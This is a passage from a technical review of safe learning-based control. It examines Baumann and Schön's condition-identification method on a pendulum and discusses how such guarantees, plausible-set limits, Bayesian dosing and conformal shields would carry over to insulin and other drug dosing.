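The algorithm begins with a measurement $y$ that carries some information about the condition but may not settle it. For the pendulum it is a photograph of the weight. For a patient it might be a kidney test, last month's average insulin dose, or a motion sensor that suggests exercise. The controller also has records of $n$ earlier cases, each with its measurement and its condition. It estimates the probability of condition $c$ as

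$$\hat p_c(y)=\mathbf{1}_c^{\top}(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}K_y$$

Here $K_y$ contains the similarities between $y$ and each earlier measurement, and $K$ contains the similarities among the earlier measurements. The vector $\mathbf{1}_c$ has a 1 for each earlier measurement taken in condition $c$ and a 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the estimate from fitting noise in the data. Roughly, the formula gives the share of similar earlier measurements that were taken in condition $c$.

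The controller then calculates a bound, $\Delta p_c(y)$, on the error in this estimate. The bound accounts for the scarcity of records, for each record showing one outcome instead of a probability, and for some records being labeled with the wrong condition. The term for scarcity is $\sqrt{\Gamma}\,\varrho(y)$, where $\Gamma$ limits how irregular the true probabilities can be and $\varrho(y)$ shrinks as similar cases accumulate. Baumann and Schön set $\Gamma$ to 2. With no records and similarities scaled to a maximum of 1, $\varrho(y)$ is 1 and the term is 1.41. An estimated probability cannot be wrong by more than 1, so at this stage the bound is useless and the controller has to identify the condition by experiment.

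The controller accepts a condition only if

$$\hat p_c(y)-\Delta p_c(y) > p_{\text{safe}}$$

where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.85 with an error bound of 0.10 fails, because the true probability could be as low as 0.75. An estimate of 0.93 with a bound of 0.05 passes.

The published formula for the allowance for wrong records seems to contain a slip. It includes a term that multiplies the probability that a record is right, $1-\delta_{\text{MMD}}$, by a factor close to 1 wherever data are plentiful. At $\delta_{\text{MMD}}=0.01$, this would make the error bound about 0.99, and the controller could never accept anything. Using the probability that a record is wrong, $\delta_{\text{MMD}}$, instead would make sense and would fit the confidence above 70 percent that the paper reports for some photographs.

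If no condition passes, the controller runs the universally safe setting, records the response and compares it with a stored response for each known condition. A close match identifies the condition. If nothing matches, the controller treats the response as evidence of a new condition and stores it. Either way the classifier gains a record, so it should need fewer experiments over time. Once the controller has a condition, it runs a SafeOpt trial with the settings that are safe in that condition.

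### Measuring the distance between two responses

The comparison uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between probability distributions. Take all functions of the readings up to a fixed limit on size and irregularity. Each function has one average under the first distribution and another under the second, and the MMD is the largest gap between the two averages that any of these functions can produce. For a suitable measure of similarity $k$, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD between $r$ new readings $X$ and $r$ stored readings $Z$ can be estimated directly:

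$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(X_i,X_j)+\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(Z_i,Z_j)-\frac{2}{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(X_i,Z_j)$$

This is the average similarity within the new response, plus that within the stored response, minus twice the average similarity between the two.

Suppose a patient's glucose settles at 208 and 212 mg/dL in two trials of 1 unit of insulin. The stored readings are 206 and 214 for a sensitivity of 40, and 186 and 194 for a sensitivity of 60. With $k(x,z)=e^{-(x-z)^2/800}$, which treats readings 20 mg/dL apart as moderately similar, the squared MMD between the patient's readings and the stored ones is less than 0.001 for a sensitivity of 40 and 0.74 for a sensitivity of 60. The patient's sensitivity therefore appears to be 40.

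Two readings can agree by luck, however, so the threshold for a match depends on $r$. Baumann and Schön count a response as a match if

$$\text{MMD}^2 < 2\sqrt{\frac{2k_{\max}}{r}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta'}}\right)$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the largest possible similarity and $\delta'$ is up to three times the permitted error $\delta_{\text{MMD}}$. For two readings and a permitted error of 1 percent, the threshold is almost 8. The squared MMD cannot exceed 2 when similarities run from 0 to 1, so both stored conditions would match and the test would decide nothing.

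To guarantee the right answer, the method also needs the true squared MMD between conditions to exceed about twice the threshold, or $24/\sqrt{r}$ for a permitted error of 1 percent. This requires at least 145 readings even when the conditions differ as much as possible, and about 2,300 when their squared MMD is 0.5.

These readings also have to be nearly independent. Successive readings from a moving pole or a glucose sensor are almost identical, so each adds little information. In *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems*, Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020) measure how strongly readings depend on each other at increasing gaps, then keep only readings that are far enough apart. The test does not apply to systems in which this dependence persists however long the gap, but the procedure reveals such cases because the measured dependence does not fall.

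### What the guarantee promises

Baumann and Schön prove a lower bound on the chance that a single experiment breaks no safety constraint:

$$p_{\text{safe}}\;(1-\delta_{\text{safe}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{class}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{MMD}})$$

In this product, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the risk that a setting is unsafe even though the condition was identified correctly, $\delta_{\text{class}}$ is the risk that the classifier's error bound fails, and $\delta_{\text{MMD}}$ is the risk that an identification experiment picks the wrong condition. When the controller identifies the condition by experiment, the two classifier terms drop out and the guarantee is $(1-\delta_{\text{safe}})(1-\delta_{\text{MMD}})$. The table sets each $\delta$ to 0.01, and its last column assumes that errors in different experiments are independent.

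| How the controller finds the condition | One safe experiment | Ten safe experiments in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Identification experiment | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Classifier, $p_{\text{safe}}=0.95$ | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Classifier, $p_{\text{safe}}=0.8$ | 0.78 | 0.08 |

These lower bounds apply to a single experiment, and a course of treatment contains many. A patient who takes three mealtime doses a day takes 90 in a month. If the designer wants a 95 percent chance that none of them causes harm, and adds up the risks, each dose may carry a risk of at most 0.056 percent. The threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$ would then have to exceed 0.9994 even if every $\delta$ were zero. A classifier would need an enormous number of records to reach it, so a dosing controller would nearly always have to fall back on the experiment.

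Real risks may be much lower, because the proof counts every wrong identification as a failure. If a controller mistakes a patient with a sensitivity of 20 for one with a sensitivity of 40, it gives 4.5 units and the patient's glucose settles at 160, which is higher than necessary but harmless. The same dose would kill a patient with a sensitivity of 60. The threshold doesn't distinguish between these errors. If the controller accepts 40 when its probability is 0.88, the remaining 0.12 could belong entirely to more sensitive patients. A dosing controller should instead limit the total probability of the conditions in which the proposed dose would do harm.

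The proof also doesn't account for wrong labels in SafeOpt's records, although it allows for them in the classifier's. Suppose the controller gives 4.5 units to a patient with a sensitivity of 20 but records the result under a sensitivity of 60. The record then wrongly shows that a patient with a sensitivity of 60 had a safe glucose of 160 after 4.5 units. SafeOpt may choose that dose for the next patient whose sensitivity really is 60, and the dose could be fatal even if the controller identified that patient correctly.

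### Results on the pendulum

In the hardware experiments, a random number generator determined before each run whether the pole carried the lighter weight, the heavier one or none. A smartphone photographed the weight, and the program shrank the picture to 32 by 32 pixels. When the classifier's result was uncertain, the program balanced the pole with its safe controller while adding an oscillation that swept a range of frequencies, so that the weights would produce visibly different movements. It kept every 50th reading for the comparison. The program picked the right weight in every identification experiment, and the pole never fell.

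The classifier contributed less. After all 312 photographs, its confidence exceeded 70 percent for one of the weights, while the paper's threshold was 80 percent. The hardware results therefore mainly support the identification experiment. In tests on standard image collections, the classifier was still very uncertain about many handwritten digits after 10,000 training images. A clinic would have to collect its records one identified patient at a time.

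Baumann and Schön compared their method with ordinary SafeOpt in simulation, using a noisy measurement of the weight's height instead of a photograph. Over 1,000 iterations, SafeOpt dropped the pole 55 times when it ignored the changing weights. With identification, it never dropped the pole, whether the program ran the experiment every time or only when the classifier was unsure. If the iterations were independent, no failures in 1,000 would put the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.3 percent, far below the 22 percent that the formula allows at this threshold.

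Identifying the weight before every trial doubled the experiment time, because an identification run takes as long as a SafeOpt trial, which is 12.5 seconds for the pendulum. Using the classifier saved some of that time. If a patient needed one dinner for identification and another for each trial, half of all dinners would be on the cautious setting.

Guaranteeing a correct identification can require far more data than making one. Baumann and Schön calculate that 2,500 data points are enough to guarantee telling the heavier weight from the lighter one or from no weight. Guaranteeing the distinction between the lighter weight and no weight would take about 350,000, although 2,500 were enough in practice. The required number grows with the inverse square of the separation between conditions, so needing 140 times as much data means that these two are about 12 times closer together. A glucose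 sensor that takes a reading every five minutes would need nine days to produce 2,500 readings and more than three years to produce 350,000.

Even the figure of 2,500 may be too high. If it counts raw readings, keeping every 50th leaves only 50, fewer than the 145 that the formula requires for conditions that differ as much as possible, at a permitted error of 1 percent. The pendulum results are encouraging evidence that the method works on that machine, but they do not confirm the guarantee.

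### Responses that do not settle

Nobody appears to have published a test of this algorithm on patients or in a patient simulator. The closest recent work on simulated diabetes, by Kwon and colleagues, uses continuous weights instead of a list of conditions, so it has no threshold for accepting a condition. Whether the pendulum results would carry over to dosing therefore depends on the assumptions.

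The comparison of responses assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the statistical pattern of the readings stays the same over time. A balanced pole is stationary because it wobbles around the upright position in much the same way throughout. Glucose after a dose of insulin is moving from one level to another, and Solowjow and colleagues exclude such data. Readings taken over several days at a constant background rate are closer to stationary, but meals, sleep and activity keep shifting the pattern. If readings four hours apart count as independent, collecting 145 of them takes 24 days, during which the patient stays on the cautious setting.

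A designer could treat each complete response to a meal as one data point. Glucose can then follow any pattern within a response, provided the responses are comparable, with similar meals and starting glucose. At three suitable meals a day, collecting 145 responses still takes seven weeks.

The MMD can work on measurements of the human body with less data than this if no guarantee is required. Solowjow and colleagues attached motion sensors to the shoes of 35 healthy people, who walked on a treadmill with and without a brace that stiffened one knee. The program gave each walk the label of the most similar other walk. With only 25 readings per walk, it was right 95.7 percent of the time, while two standard classifiers achieved 86.9 and 92.5 percent. It recognised almost all unbraced walks but mistook about one in twelve braced walks for normal ones. In dosing, such one-sided errors could all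 affect the patients the test is supposed to protect.

Learning takes so much data mostly because the controller assumes so little about how the patient responds. With a model of the patient, one dose may be enough to identify the patient's condition. After 3 units, the three invented patients settle at 190, 130 and 70 mg/dL. Suppose the random variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and the controller takes any reading below 100 as a sign of the most sensitive patient. It then has a 0.13 percent chance of mistaking that patient for a less sensitive one. This result depends on the model and the assumed noise being accurate, and a single faulty sensor reading could make the identification wrong. For dosing, relying on a model still seems better than assuming little, because weeks of cautious treatment also do harm.

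### When a condition is missing from the records

The algorithm starts with no stored responses and adds them as it encounters new conditions. On the pendulum, all three conditions appear within a few runs. A clinic might treat thousands of patients before seeing one with a rare hormone deficiency, and that patient's response will match nothing in the records. Since the starting setting may not be safe for this patient, the controller should call a clinician instead of exploring, much as the drone controller of Berkenkamp and colleagues defers to an expert.

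A response that matches no stored patient may also come from a fault, such as a displaced sensor or a partly blocked tube. A controller that treats the faulty readings as a new condition will learn doses for a kind of patient who doesn't exist. *Control of Neuromuscular Blockade in the Presence of Sensor Faults* (Lemos, Magalhães and colleagues, 2005) addresses part of this problem for muscle relaxants. Its controller, which was tested in surgical patients, uses statistical inference and a prediction of the next reading to bridge interruptions in the signal.

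The algorithm also assumes that once the condition is known, the measurement $y$ gives no further information about safety. A photograph of the weight satisfies this assumption because the photograph has no influence on how the pole moves. In dosing, the assumption can easily fail. For example, the patient's current glucose violates it because the same dose is more dangerous at 120 than at 250, whatever the patient's sensitivity.

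### Conditions that resemble each other

No statistical test is guaranteed to detect every difference between two distributions, since a difference may be too small to detect with the available data. Baumann and Schön therefore count two situations as different conditions only if their squared MMD exceeds a minimum, and treat smaller differences as variation within one condition. This is sensible for a pendulum, where a slightly heavier weight hardly changes the best controller.

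Small differences in response can matter a great deal in dosing. Suppose a patient with a sensitivity of 50 and another with a sensitivity of 60 fall into the same category. After a test dose of 1 unit, they settle at 200 and 190 mg/dL, a gap no larger than the random variation. The first can safely take 3.6 units, but that dose would lower the second to 34 mg/dL. The propofol patients who respond alike at low concentrations but differently at surgical ones present the same danger. The minimum separation between categories should therefore depend on whether the same doses are safe for both patients, not just on how different their responses look.

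Oliveira, Hespanha and colleagues grouped similar patient models under a shared controller in simulations of a muscle relaxant, to avoid constantly switching controllers. A similar grouping would work for safety if the shared setting suits the most vulnerable member of the group. Merging the invented patients with sensitivities of 40 and 60 gives a shared limit of 3 units, so the patient with a sensitivity of 40 no longer benefits from being identified, though the patient with a sensitivity of 20 still does.

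Baumann and Schön also tested the acceptance threshold on conditions that are hard to tell apart. They simulated five weights of different heights, the last two only 0.125 apart, with a measurement error of 0.1. When the heights were far apart, the classifier made no errors even at a threshold of 0.5. For one of the two closest heights, the classifier seldom reached any threshold, and was often wrong when it did. Raising the threshold reduced the errors and sent more cases to the identification experiment.

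That experiment compares the new response with the stored ones in turn and stops at the first match, so if two conditions match, their order determines which one is chosen. A dosing controller should check the stored responses of the most sensitive patients first, so that a tie leads to the lower dose.

### A test dose that is also treatment

A program can shake a pendulum to identify its load without harming it, but a patient should get a test dose only if that dose is also reasonable treatment. The 3 units in the example, a dose safe for every patient, meet this condition. If the response then suggests a sensitivity of 40, which calls for 4.5 units in total, the controller may give another 1.5 units. It must not give the full 4.5, because the patient has already received 3.

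At the start of surgery, anaesthetists often give a large dose of a muscle relaxant to paralyse the patient quickly. This also serves as a test dose, because its effect on a hand muscle shows how the patient responds. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control of neuromuscular blockade* (Mendonça, Magalhães and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that uses this response to control dosing of the relaxant atracurium. The system contains 100 patient models, generated to cover the variation among real patients, and a controller tuned to each. Every 20 seconds it compares the measured paralysis with each model's prediction, and it uses the controller whose model has had the smallest recent error. It keeps each choice for a minimum time to avoid flipping back and forth between controllers.

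This is the closest clinical use comes to identifying a condition before choosing a policy, but it lacks the safeguards. The program always picks the best match among its 100 models, even a poor one, and never flags a patient who fits none of them. Mendonça and colleagues found that a version that reacted quickly to each new reading could select the wrong controller and make the infusion oscillate, and that averaging over a longer period helped. Of the two surgical cases they show, the one with more averaging went better, but a comparison between two different patients is weak evidence for a design choice.

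Teixeira, Mendonça and colleagues tested a similar system in *Automatic control of the NMB level in general anaesthesia*, with each simulated patient's own model missing from the bank. The target was 10 percent of normal muscle activity. With atracurium, the average error after settling was 0.5 percentage points, but settling took 167 minutes on average, longer than many operations. In a case where no stored model was close to the patient, the error was 3.3 points. A correction based on the patient's steady response reduced it to 1.0.

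The researchers then used the system in real operations with another relaxant, rocuronium, and report three cases. The anaesthetist was satisfied and never had to take over. However, the researchers could not apply the correction because the patients' responses never held steady for long enough, even though the patients were lying still and receiving a continuous infusion.

Teixeira and colleagues start the infusion with a randomly chosen controller, which would be reckless with insulin. Dosing errors with a muscle relaxant are less dangerous because the patient is already on a ventilator and the anaesthetist can reverse the paralysis with another drug at the end of the operation. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that the method would be safe where a wrong choice could kill within the hour.

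### When the condition changes after identification

Identifying a patient's condition helps only until the condition changes. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) presents a program that handles changes during the search. It predicts the result of each trial and compares the prediction with the measurement. If the difference is larger than noise and the model's uncertainty can explain, the program discards its data, returns to a backup controller that is safe in every condition, and starts exploring again. In tests on a small drone, it stayed safe through changes that made ordinary SafeOpt fail.

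The proof assumes that the patient's condition stays the same for a minimum time, that the program detects every important change, and that the setting in use when a change occurs does not cause a failure. The last assumption is the hardest to meet in dosing. Suppose the controller has correctly identified a sensitivity of 40 and gives 4.5 units, and the patient then goes for a long run that raises the sensitivity to 60. The formula now predicts a final glucose below zero. Comparing predicted and measured glucose would reveal the change, but only after the insulin was in the body.

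To satisfy the assumption, each dose has to be safe in the identified condition and in any condition the patient might enter while the drug is still acting. If the sensitivity could rise from 40 to 50, the limit is 3.6 units instead of 4.5. If it could rise to 60, the limit is back at 3 units, the same as without identification. Identification therefore helps most with lasting differences between patients. For exercise or illness, the controller needs a warning before the dose, such as the patient telling the pump about a planned run.

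## Relaxing the dose limit as the estimate improves

Sorting patients into kinds works when there are only a few kinds and they are different enough to tell apart. Insulin sensitivity varies by degree, so many patients fall between any two categories a designer might choose. For a trait like this, the controller can raise the dose without an exact estimate, once it has ruled out the values at which the larger dose would do harm.

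### Keeping only the plausible values

Let $\mathcal{C}_t$ be the set of conditions that are still plausible after $t$ observations. After giving a dose $d_t$ and measuring a response $y_t$, the controller keeps the conditions that could have produced that response:

$$\mathcal{C}_t=\{c\in\mathcal{C}_{t-1}:\;|y_t-f(d_t,c)|\leq E\}$$

Here $f(d_t,c)$ is the response that a model predicts in condition $c$, and $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The controller then permits a dose $d$ only if it is safe for every condition left in the set:

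$$g_i(d,c)\geq 0\quad\text{for all } c\in\mathcal{C}_t \text{ and all } i$$

Before the first dose, $\mathcal{C}_0$ contains every condition the designer considered, so this requirement is the same as the one for a universally safe setting. Each observation can only remove conditions, so the range of permitted doses can grow but never shrink as long as the patient stays the same.

The invented patient's glucose starts at 250 mg/dL, settles at $250-s\,d$ after a dose of $d$ units, and must not fall below 70. The sensitivity $s$ can now be any value up to 60, which limits the first dose to 180/60 = 3 units. The controller gives 2 units and measures a fall of 40 mg/dL, with an error of at most 10. The true fall is between 30 and 50, so the sensitivity is between 15 and 25, and the limit rises to 180/25 = 7.2 units.

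That is the largest dose that avoids harm, but it is probably too much. If the target is 120 mg/dL, the controller can choose the dose that would bring the most sensitive plausible patient down to the target, which is 130/25 = 5.2 units. The patient then settles between 120 and 172 mg/dL, below the ceiling of 180 that no single first dose could guarantee. These doses are totals, so the controller may add only 3.2 units while the first 2 are still working.

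After the same reading, the step-by-step rule from SafeOpt's successor LoSBO would have allowed only 4.2 units. LoSBO allows less because it assumes only that no unit lowers glucose by more than 60, whereas the plausible-set rule relies on the formula, which assumes that the seventh unit works like the first. If each unit beyond the fourth had twice the effect, a patient with a measured sensitivity of 25 would end with glucose below zero after 7.2 units. A designer who doubts the model at high doses can also cap each increase, for instance at twice the largest dose already tried.

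Real sensors have no strict maximum error. If readings are within 10 mg/dL only 95 percent of the time, each observation has a 5 percent chance of removing the patient's true sensitivity from the set. Over ten independent observations, the chance of this happening at least once is 40 percent. To be 95 percent confident over all ten, the designer can require 99.5 percent confidence at each observation. With normally distributed errors, this widens the error allowance from 10 to about 14 mg/dL and lowers the limit after the first dose from 7.2 to 6.6 units.

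Sometimes no single sensitivity fits all the readings. Say the controller gives 5.2 units the next evening and glucose falls by 160, to 90 mg/dL. That implies a sensitivity between 29 and 33, but the first dose implied 15 to 25. The patient is unharmed, but the model, one of the readings, or the assumption that the patient has not changed is wrong. Since the controller cannot determine which, it should discard the estimate and return to the starting limit, allowing for the insulin that is still active.

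With several uncertain parameters, a controller cannot check every plausible patient, so it usually checks a sample. *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control* (2025) tests this approach on simulated glucose control. Its controller draws several patient models that fit the measurements so far, then plans insulin doses that keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all of them. It kept glucose within both limits in all 100 runs, while a controller that planned with a single standard model broke a limit in 44. In one of the standard controller's runs, glucose fell to about 60 mg/dL. A sample can still miss the most sensitive patients, who matter most. If the controller draws 20 models at random, there is a 36 percent chance that none comes from the most sensitive 5 percent.

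### How much a small dose can teach

The size of the test dose determines how much the controller can relax the dose limit. An error of 10 mg/dL in the measured fall becomes an error of $10/d$ in the sensitivity, so a small dose $d$ leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities. The table shows what the controller would learn about a patient whose true sensitivity is 20 if the measured fall happened to be exact.

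| Test dose (units) | Measured fall (mg/dL) | Plausible sensitivity | New limit (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 0 to 60 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 to 40 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 to 30 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 to 25 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 17 to 23 | 7.7 |

Testing with 0.25 units rules out nothing, so the patient stays at 3 units. Testing with 0.5 units rules out only the most sensitive third of the range. Testing with 3 units instead of 2 gains little, so a designer might reasonably use 2 and keep a margin in case a patient is worse than the assumed worst case.

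Repeating a small dose can make up for its size, but it can take many doses. If the errors are random and independent, 16 doses of 0.5 units narrow the range as much as one dose of 2 units. Repetition cannot remove a constant sensor bias. A better measurement is often the safer option, because halving the error narrows the range as much as doubling the dose. One unit followed by a reading accurate to within 5 mg/dL also gives a range of 15 to 25.

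Some patients gain nothing from the test. In a patient with a sensitivity of 60, a 2-unit dose lowers glucose by 120, which implies a sensitivity of at least 55. The range still includes 60, so the limit correctly stays at 3 units. Relaxing the limit mostly helps resistant patients, for whom the starting dose works worst.

### Widening the set when the patient may have changed

The controller has now settled on 5.2 units for a patient with a sensitivity between 15 and 25. The patient goes for a long run, which raises the sensitivity by half, so the upper end of the range becomes 37.5. At that sensitivity, 5.2 units would take glucose from 250 to 55 mg/dL.

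The remedy is to add back every value that the condition could have reached since the last observation. If exercise may have raised the sensitivity by up to half, the plausible range becomes 15 to 37.5. The limit drops from 7.2 to 4.8 units, and the dose that avoids passing 120 drops from 5.2 to about 3.5. The lower end stays at 15 because the patient may have skipped the run. Illness can reduce sensitivity, so after a fever the controller would extend the range downwards. The overdose limit would stay the same, but the wider range would indicate that glucose may stay high.

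Patients do not report every change, so the range also has to widen with time. Suppose sensitivity can rise by at most 2 mg/dL per unit each hour. Without a new observation, the limit falls from 7.2 units to 4.9 after six hours and is back at 3 after 17.5 hours. The assumed rate of change is as important as the starting range and needs similar evidence to justify it. If the rate is too low, the controller can overdose patients whose sensitivity rises quickly, while too high a rate returns the limit to its starting value before the patient has benefited much from the estimate.

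Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, study a related problem, in which a patient is within limits at every clinical check but can come to harm between checks. They prove that strict enough limits at the checks keep the patient within the real limits throughout, with high probability. For instance, if glucose can fall by 2 mg/dL per minute, it must be at least 80 at each check to stay above 70 with checks every 5 minutes, and at least 130 with checks every 30 minutes. Their program also chooses when to make the next check, and in their experiments this was both safer and more effective than checking at equal intervals. A dosing controller can also lower the dose or schedule the next measurement sooner when its estimate is getting old.

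### Bayesian dosing from measured drug levels

Hospitals already adjust doses of some drugs this way, which they call Bayesian dosing or model-informed precision dosing. The usual example is vancomycin, an antibiotic that treats serious infections but can damage the kidneys. Its effect depends on exposure, measured as the area under the curve of blood concentration over 24 hours (AUC). Once levels are steady, the AUC equals the daily dose divided by the clearance, the volume of blood the body clears of the drug each hour.

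*A prospective feasibility study evaluating the implementation of model-informed precision dosing* describes the procedure in critically ill children. A clinician enters the child's age, weight, height and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The program uses a model of earlier patients to predict how the child will handle the drug. This prediction is the prior, which the program updates with the child's own data before recommending a dose. For vancomycin, the target is an AUC at least 400 times the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing.

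The update is a weighted average. On a logarithmic scale, with $\tau$ for the spread among patients and $\sigma$ for the uncertainty of the measurement,

$$\ln CL=\frac{\ln CL_{\text{prior}}/\tau^2+\ln CL_{\text{measured}}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+1/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose typical patients clear 4 litres an hour, with a spread of 0.4 on the log scale, and a blood level suggests that this patient clears 6, with an uncertainty of 0.2 on the same scale. The measurement gets four times the weight of the prior, so the estimate is 5.5 litres an hour. To reach an AUC of 500, the program would raise the daily dose from 2,000 to about 2,770 mg.

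Bayesian dosing usually picks the dose that would hit the target if the middle of the estimate were correct, whereas the plausible-set rule picks a dose that is safe for the most vulnerable patient who still fits the data. At 2,770 mg, the AUC has a 95 percent chance of lying between about 350 and 710. To keep the chance of exceeding 600 to at most 5 percent, doctors would have to lower the dose to about 2,470 mg, which would raise the chance of an AUC below 400 from 11 to 27 percent. The lower dose could be the worse choice for a patient with a severe infection.

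Predictions from the prior alone are often inaccurate. *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, a study of adults in intensive care, compared published models on 67 courses of vancomycin not used to choose among them. The best single model's predictions were off by 30.2 percent on average, and a tool that picked a model to suit each patient reduced this only to 28.4 percent. Predictions of a third concentration were most accurate when the program used both earlier measurements.

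A second measurement can improve dosing a lot. The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* cites a study by Schatz and colleagues of 561 critically ill patients on another antibiotic, piperacillin–tazobactam. Model-guided dosing reached the target in over 77 percent of cases after one measured drug level and in over 90 percent after a second within 24 hours.

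Bayesian dosing is well established for a few drugs. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a survey of 190 clinicians, 65 percent said they used it. Most respondents were pharmacists at academic hospitals, who probably use it more than others do. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026) found only 15 studies of routine use, 11 of them on vancomycin, and did not formally assess their risk of bias.

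The dose goes up when a measured drug level shows faster clearance than expected, and comes down again if a later level is high or creatinine rises. The method does not guarantee any limit on harm. Its safety depends on a clinician having hours to review each recommendation, which is not possible with an insulin pump that doses every five minutes.

### Shields whose margin follows the prediction error

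An automatic controller needs some other check on its estimate. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built one for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity change from one episode to the next. The robot cannot measure any of these. The program predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions learned in advance, and keeps refitting the weights to the robot's recent movements. The weights serve as the estimate of these hidden conditions, and the program can update them quickly because it retrains nothing else.

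When the robot is close enough to danger to need a check, the program draws several candidate actions and gives each a score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\nu(\hat{s}_{t+1})-2L\,\Gamma_t$$

Here $\nu$ is the safety margin at the predicted next state, $L$ is the most the margin can change per unit of prediction error, and $\Gamma_t$ is an allowance for that error. The program picks at random among the best-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the highest-scoring action.

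The allowance comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past errors to set a bound on the next one. In its basic form, the program sorts its past prediction errors from smallest to largest and uses one near the end of the list as the allowance. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 percent, it uses the 98th smallest. If the next error is like the earlier ones, it exceeds this value at most 2 percent of the time. With fewer than 49 past errors, no finite allowance would be large enough for that rate. The robots used the adaptive version, which also adjusts the allowance over time so that it grows when the predictions get worse.

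An insulin dose with a predicted glucose low of 85 mg/dL would pass with an allowance of 12 mg/dL but fail with one of 20. The limit therefore relaxes when predictions are accurate and tightens again when they are poor. The controller does not need to identify why the patient has changed, which is an advantage over relying on a list of possible causes. But like any method that compares predicted with measured glucose, it reacts only after the patient has received the insulin.

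The paper's theorem bounds the long-run share of time steps at which the robot breaks a constraint:

$$\text{violation rate}\;\leq\;\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

The permitted failure rate of the predictions is $\delta$, which the experiments set at 2 percent, and $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. The bound is 2 percent if the shield always finds a safe action, and about 7 percent if it fails to find one at 5 percent of steps. However, the theorem guarantees only that $\bar\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound allows violations at every step. Even 2 percent would be a lot for a patient, since a glucose sensor that takes 288 readings a day could show about six violations in that time.

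The experimental results are better than the theorem suggests. The researchers tested the robots with extra obstacles and with hidden parameters outside the training range. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, kept violations low with little loss of performance. Rival algorithms generally did worse at balancing safety and performance, even though they received the true values of the hidden parameters. The full check ran on 7 to 29 percent of steps.

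These robots look only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors build up over longer periods, but insulin dosing requires forecasts hours ahead. The diabetes shield from Kwon and colleagues, which comes from the same research group, forecasts glucose over two hours with an average error of 2.8 mg/dL. That error is small, but the training and test data came from the same simulator. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress may make the forecasts invalid. An adaptive margin would widen in response, but theirs is fixed at 10 mg/dL.

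### A conformal gate for insulin

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) applies conformal prediction directly to insulin doses. Every three minutes, a learning program proposes a dose of 0 to 3 units, using Thompson sampling while it trains. A second program forecasts the next 30 minutes of glucose. The dose passes if, after an allowance for forecasting errors, both a weighted average of the predicted glucose and its rate of fall stay within limits. If the dose fails, the system substitutes the largest smaller dose it can find that passes, or zero if none does. It then applies fixed caps on active insulin and on late-night doses.

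This design is attractive for dosing because it cuts a risky dose to an acceptable size instead of rejecting it. But the probability that the gate is meant to enforce covers only the 30-minute forecast, which ends well before rapid-acting insulin reaches its peak. A dose can therefore pass the gate and cause low glucose an hour later.

Liu and colleagues also switch off the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, because the patient certainly needs insulin then and a false alarm would prolong the high glucose. But controllers also tend to stack doses in this situation. With the check off, the main protection is the caps on active insulin, which do not depend on the estimate of the patient's sensitivity.

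They tested the system on virtual adults in the UVA/Padova simulator, with 30 days of training and 14 of evaluation.

| Controller | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mealtime doses | 15.0% | 0% |
| Conventional feedback controller | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Predictive controller with Thompson sampling | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| Learning program with the conformal gate | 83.8% | 8.8% |

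The gated system clearly did best overall, but it left patients below 70 mg/dL for 8.8 percent of the time, or more than two hours a day. Clinicians usually aim for less than 4 percent. The other feedback controllers were so poor that beating them is weak evidence of safety. Relaxing the dose limit went too far in this case, since the fixed doses caused no low glucose at all, though they left patients' glucose far too high for most of the day. The paper's summary gives a higher time in range, 87.9 percent, which matches the average of the three adults whose results it shows separately.

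### Shifting weight from a safe controller to a learned one

Both shields accept or reject particular actions. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, average two controllers instead:

$$a(s)=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}(s)+(1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{learned}}(s)$$

The safe controller uses a patient model to plan several steps ahead without breaking a constraint, takes the first step, and then plans again. The learned controller has no patient model and improves with experience. The weight $\beta(s)$ starts close to 1 in every state $s$, so the safe controller makes nearly all of the first decisions. As data accumulate, the program sets each state's weight to the value it estimates will bring the highest long-term reward.

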